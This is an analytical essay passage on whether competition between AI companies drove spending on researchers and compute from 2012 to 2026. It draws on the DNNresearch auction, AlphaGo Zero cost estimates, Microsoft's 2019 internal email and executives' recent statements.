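### The auction at Lake Tahoe

The bidding for AlexNet's creators is the best-documented case of early rivalry. In *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, a Wired extract from his book *Genius Makers*, Metz (2021) describes how it began. In autumn 2012, Baidu offered $12 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever for a few years. Hinton asked whether he could seek other offers first, and Baidu agreed. Companies would pay far more to buy a business than to hire three academics, so the three set up DNNresearch, which had no products and no plans to make any.

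In December 2012, Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old start-up in London, bid for Geoffrey Hinton's company. Hinton ran the auction by email and did not tell the bidders who their rivals were. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind, which could offer only its own shares, soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, while the bids were still rising, and sold to Google because he and his students wanted to work there.

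Accounts differ on when Microsoft dropped out of the auction. According to the Wired extract, it left for the last time at about $22 million. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which draws on documents from the auction, reports that Microsoft quit after the price passed $30 million and came back at $37 million. If the documents are right, three large companies were each willing to pay at least $37 million for a company with three employees.

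The price rose to $44 million, 3.7 times Baidu's first offer. This is only a rough guide to how much rivalry can add, because Baidu first proposed to hire the researchers rather than buy a company, and an opening offer is usually below the most a buyer would pay. There was also only one such team, so rivalry could only raise its price, whereas manufacturers can make more chips when companies compete to buy them. The $44 million would have bought 88,000 of the gaming cards that trained AlexNet.

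A company can also learn from its rivals' bids. Kai Yu, who had first urged Baidu to hire Hinton, believed the auction helped his superiors see how important deep learning would be. A company that learns this from other companies' bids may spend more even if it doesn't care about beating them. Only the bidders could learn it this way, though. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* did not give the price and mentioned only an earlier $600,000 gift from Google to Hinton's research group.

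### From hiring researchers to buying computers

The auction affected DeepMind too. Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, had always told employees that the company would stay independent. According to Metz and colleagues, once large companies began to compete for researchers, he decided he had to sell. Google offered $650 million and completed the purchase in January 2014. Facebook offered the founders more money for themselves, but would not agree to ban military uses of the technology or let an independent board oversee it.

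Facebook had started its own AI laboratory a month earlier under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks. In May 2014 Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had worked on the billion-weight networks at Google and Stanford.

Rivalry led more directly to the founding of OpenAI. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and was angry at losing it to Google. In July 2015 he quarrelled with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, about whether AI would destroy humanity, and by the end of the year he had helped found a competing laboratory. Musk was competing for control of a technology he considered dangerous, so expected profits would be a poor guide to how much he was willing to spend.

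All of this spending was on people. OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion but reportedly collected only about $130 million, and most of that money went to salaries in the early years. Baidu's best-known result under Ng, the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, needed only 16 GPUs for five days. With a fixed budget, higher salaries would have left less money for chips.

However, hiring the right people could lead a company to buy more computers. When Krizhevsky arrived at Google in 2013, he found that its machine-learning programs all ran on CPUs. According to Metz's *Genius Makers*, he bought a machine with a GPU from a local electronics shop, put it in a closet near his desk and trained his networks on it. In spring 2014 Google's engineers decided to order 40,000 GPUs for about $130 million, three times the price of DNNresearch. Google's finance staff reportedly wanted to refuse,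 but Page approved the order because he thought deep learning was the company's future.

This order is the clearest link between the auction and spending on computation, but rivalry may not have caused it. Page reportedly justified it by Google's own future, not by what Microsoft or Baidu might do. Google also had profitable uses for the chips, such as predicting which advertisements people would click. The 40,000 GPUs were shared among many products and experiments, not used for one large training run. Two years later, Google trained Xception, one of its larger networks, on 60 GPUs.

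DeepMind's sale to Google also links competition to higher spending. DeepMind started in 2010 with about $2.25 million from its first major investor, far too little for the training runs that made it famous. Competition for researchers led Hassabis to sell, and the sale gave his researchers access to Google's computers. Without the sale, they would probably have run much smaller experiments for at least a few years.

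Later figures suggest that companies increase spending on researchers and hardware together. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* examined the cost of developing four language models, including experiments. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost, including equity, and hardware for 47% to 64%. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4, while the cost of the hardware used in development rose from $4 million to $90 million, so the staff share changed little. A researcher with more chips can test more ideas, so a company that has paid heavily for researchers has good reason to buy chips for them too. But both kinds of spending would also rise if the company expected more from AI, and four models from 2020 to 2023 are weak evidence about 2012.

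### What did AlphaGo cost?

The jump in the largest training runs began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, so it is the obvious place to look for rivalry over computation. There seems to be no good estimate of what the original program cost, though people often repeat $35 million for its successor, AlphaGo Zero.

The figure comes from *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, a blog post that first works out the cost of a three-day version of the experiment. The program played 4.9 million games against itself and took 0.4 seconds over each move. At an average of 211 moves per game, that would keep

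4.9 million × 211 × 0.4 seconds ÷ 259,200 seconds ≈ 1,595 machines

busy for three days. The post assumes that each machine had four of Google's TPU chips, and that each chip cost $6.50 an hour, Google's rental price in March 2018:

1,595 machines × 4 TPUs × 72 hours × $6.50 ≈ $3 million

DeepMind also trained a stronger version for 40 days. It played 29 million games, 5.9 times as many, with a network twice as deep. Multiplying $3 million by 5.9 and by 2 gives about $35 million.

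The number of chips may be too high. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero* makes a similar calculation with one chip per game instead of four and gets about 2,000 TPUs. It reports that Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, confirmed this number. This would lower the cost of the longer run to about $11 million.

The rental price is an even bigger problem, because Google owned the chips. At $6.50 an hour, $35 million pays for 5.4 million chip-hours, or about 620 chips running for a year. From the estimates in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a first-generation TPU with its share of the servers and networking cost Google roughly $11,000. If hardware loses 28% of its value each year, the run used up

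620 × $11,000 × 0.28 ≈ $1.9 million

| Chips per game | At Google's rental price | At the cost of Google's own hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Four | $35 million | $1.9 million |
| One | $11 million | $0.6 million |

The lower figures fit Epoch AI's 2023 study of hardware costs much better. The most expensive of the study's 124 systems was Minerva, a Google language model from 2022, at $3.27 million. The study also included AlphaGo Zero, so its estimated cost was below that, even though Epoch AI's estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute was much higher then than it is today.

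These figures exclude electricity, salaries and earlier versions of the program. Still, DeepMind lost more than $1 billion over three years in the late 2010s, so the chips for this run were a small part of what Google was paying for. Google could approve a cost of a few million dollars without fearing a rival.

### Publicity, and how rivals reacted

Sevilla and colleagues suggested that media attention might have justified the cost of AlphaGo Zero and of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. About 200 million people watched the original AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in March 2016. If reaching each of them was worth just one cent to Google, the match was worth $2 million. Such publicity resembles the prize in Tullock's contest, because the second company to beat a Go champion would get much less of it.

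But the most famous match came before AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in a research paper. Google DeepMind (2017) gave a different reason for the work, saying that similar techniques might help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. A company would naturally prefer to give this reason in public, though DeepMind did later work on protein folding. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had expected unusually large returns from such projects.

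Some rivals competed over games. Facebook researchers published their own Go program, Darkforest, in November 2015. OpenAI also devoted much of its early work to games, choosing Dota 2 while DeepMind was working on StarCraft. Microsoft, which had bid for Hinton's company, did not join in. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, later wrote that he had been "highly dismissive" while the other laboratories competed over what he called game-playing stunts.

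Many of the largest training runs of 2016 and 2017 came from Google, which trained its translation system, Xception and the networks in its architecture search, and also owned DeepMind. Google may have been trying to stay ahead of its rivals, but it was not catching up with anyone. If fear of falling behind had been the main cause of the jump, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu would probably have responded quickly with runs of a similar size. The known record from those two years fits better with Google finding uses for computers that its rivals did not have or had not yet learned to use.

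### Microsoft in 2019

In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and co-founder Bill Gates why he had changed his mind. Google had used computers and software built for earlier projects to train BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft knew the design but needed about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure was not good enough. By then Google had had a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. Scott wrote that a measure of how well Google's search engine answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points. He had become "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

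Nadella replied the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in Microsoft's chief financial officer. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that Microsoft's support included $500 million in credits for its cloud computers.

Confino (2024) wrote that the exchange ultimately started Microsoft's investment in AI. That may overstate the email's effect. Nadella's reply suggests that he already favoured the deal, and Metz and colleagues report that he had told Scott to get it done after Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, approached him at a conference. The published copy is also heavily redacted, so other reasons may be missing. Still, a senior executive compared his company with a named rival to argue for spending on computation, and he did so privately, with no public audience to impress. No similar document from 2012 to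 2015 seems to have been made public.

Even in this case, Microsoft had an ordinary commercial motive as well as a rivalry with Google. BERT had improved Google's products, so Microsoft could have expected similar gains in its own. It might have wanted them even if Google had not existed, though without Google's example it might have taken longer to notice what was possible.

### The same chips and methods for everyone

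Companies could have raised their spending at the same time because the same technology reached all of them. Nvidia reported that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all adopting its GPUs. Researchers published their methods and moved between companies, and from November 2015 anyone could use Google's TensorFlow software for free. If these things made larger training runs worthwhile for one big company, they would have done so for the others too. An outsider could then easily mistake the simultaneous increases in spending for a response to competition.

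Epoch AI measured how fast the training compute of each leading company's top models grew up to May 2024.

| Company | Measured from | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 | 5 times | 4 to 6 |
| Meta (formerly Facebook) | July 2015 | 7 times | 5 to 10 |
| OpenAI | August 2017 | 5 times | 3 to 10 |

Companies would show similar growth rates if they were matching each other, but also if they were buying similar chips and reading the same papers. The intervals are wide enough that the true rates could differ by a factor of two or more.

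Google's decision to give TensorFlow away is hard to reconcile with the explanation that rivalry drove spending. If companies were competing for a fixed amount of profit, Google would have gained nothing by helping its rivals improve. It could have benefited in other ways, such as having more graduates who already knew its software, but that would mean the companies were not simply competing over a fixed amount of profit.

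Microsoft could buy the same GPUs as anyone else and had read the BERT paper, yet one of its own officers judged that it had fallen years behind. Shared technology was therefore not enough to make every large company invest at the same time. Some also had to decide that scale was important, and a rival's success helped persuade Microsoft.

Better evidence about timing could help separate the two accounts. If companies were reacting to rivals, their budgets should have risen after a rival's announcement, most of all at companies selling competing products. If they were reacting to technology, budgets should have risen when a new chip or method appeared, even at companies with no close competitor. But an announcement such as AlexNet's is hard to interpret because it shows both that a rival is ahead and that the method works.

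Internal budget requests would be more useful evidence. The request for Google's order of 40,000 GPUs, for instance, might show whether its engineers justified the cost by expected savings and revenue or by what Baidu and Microsoft were doing. Another test would be an event that weakened a rival without changing the technology available to everyone else, and American limits on chip sales to China come close to that. If fear of Chinese laboratories drives American spending, tighter limits should reduce that spending, unless American companies expect the Chinese laboratories to get around the limits.

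### What executives say now

By the mid-2020s, executives were publicly citing competition as a reason to spend. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He argued that Google could use any excess data centres for something else, but that falling behind the leading companies would do it more harm. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta acknowledged that his company might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but said that being too slow was the bigger risk.

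In spring 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame." According to Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, it compared the two companies' computing capacity, measured by the electric power it can draw:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (OpenAI's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | not given |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | not given |
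| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts |
| End of 2026 | not given | 3 to 4 gigawatts |
| End of 2027 | not given | 7 to 8 gigawatts |

OpenAI planned to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030 and told investors that its lead was growing. Relative position also matters in Tullock's contest, where a company's chances depend on how much it spends compared with its rivals. But OpenAI also justified its plan by saying that a shortage of computation was limiting its products. A company with more customers than it can serve would want more computers even without competitors.

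Anthropic's spending on computation quadrupled every year, but the company did not simply match OpenAI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others. Kim thought this caution would hurt Anthropic, since its service often failed under heavy demand. Yet by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was reporting more revenue than OpenAI, so a company could evidently win customers without spending the most.

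The leaders of the main laboratories have also asked for a slowdown that would apply to all of them. Amodei called for one in September 2026, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In November, Amodei proposed a law with several provisions, including one that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The contest model shows why companies might want to slow down together but not alone. Suppose two companies are competing for $100 million, and each normally spends $25 million and expects a profit of $25 million. If they agree to halve their spending, each still has an even chance of winning, and its expected profit rises to $37.5 million. But if one then secretly raises its spending to $22.9 million, its expected profit rises to $41.8 million and the other's falls to $22.9 million. Each company therefore has a reason to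 want the agreement and a reason to break it, which is a reason to ask a government to enforce it.

The calls for a slowdown are weaker evidence about spending on computation than this suggests, because the executives were mainly worried about the dangers of AI that speeds up its own development. They did not ask for limits on chip spending, and a company could keep building data centres during a 60-day wait. Leading companies may also favour rules that make it harder for others to catch up. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

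We can't tell from statements like these what motivated companies in 2012. The people who made them run companies that have to raise or justify tens of billions of dollars, and warning about the danger of falling behind helps persuade investors. Companies also stood to gain something different in 2012, when AI offered better versions of their existing products. Now they sell models directly, and customers can quickly switch to a rival's. Krizhevsky was competing to win the ImageNet contest, but against other researchers, and he spent about $1,000 on hardware.
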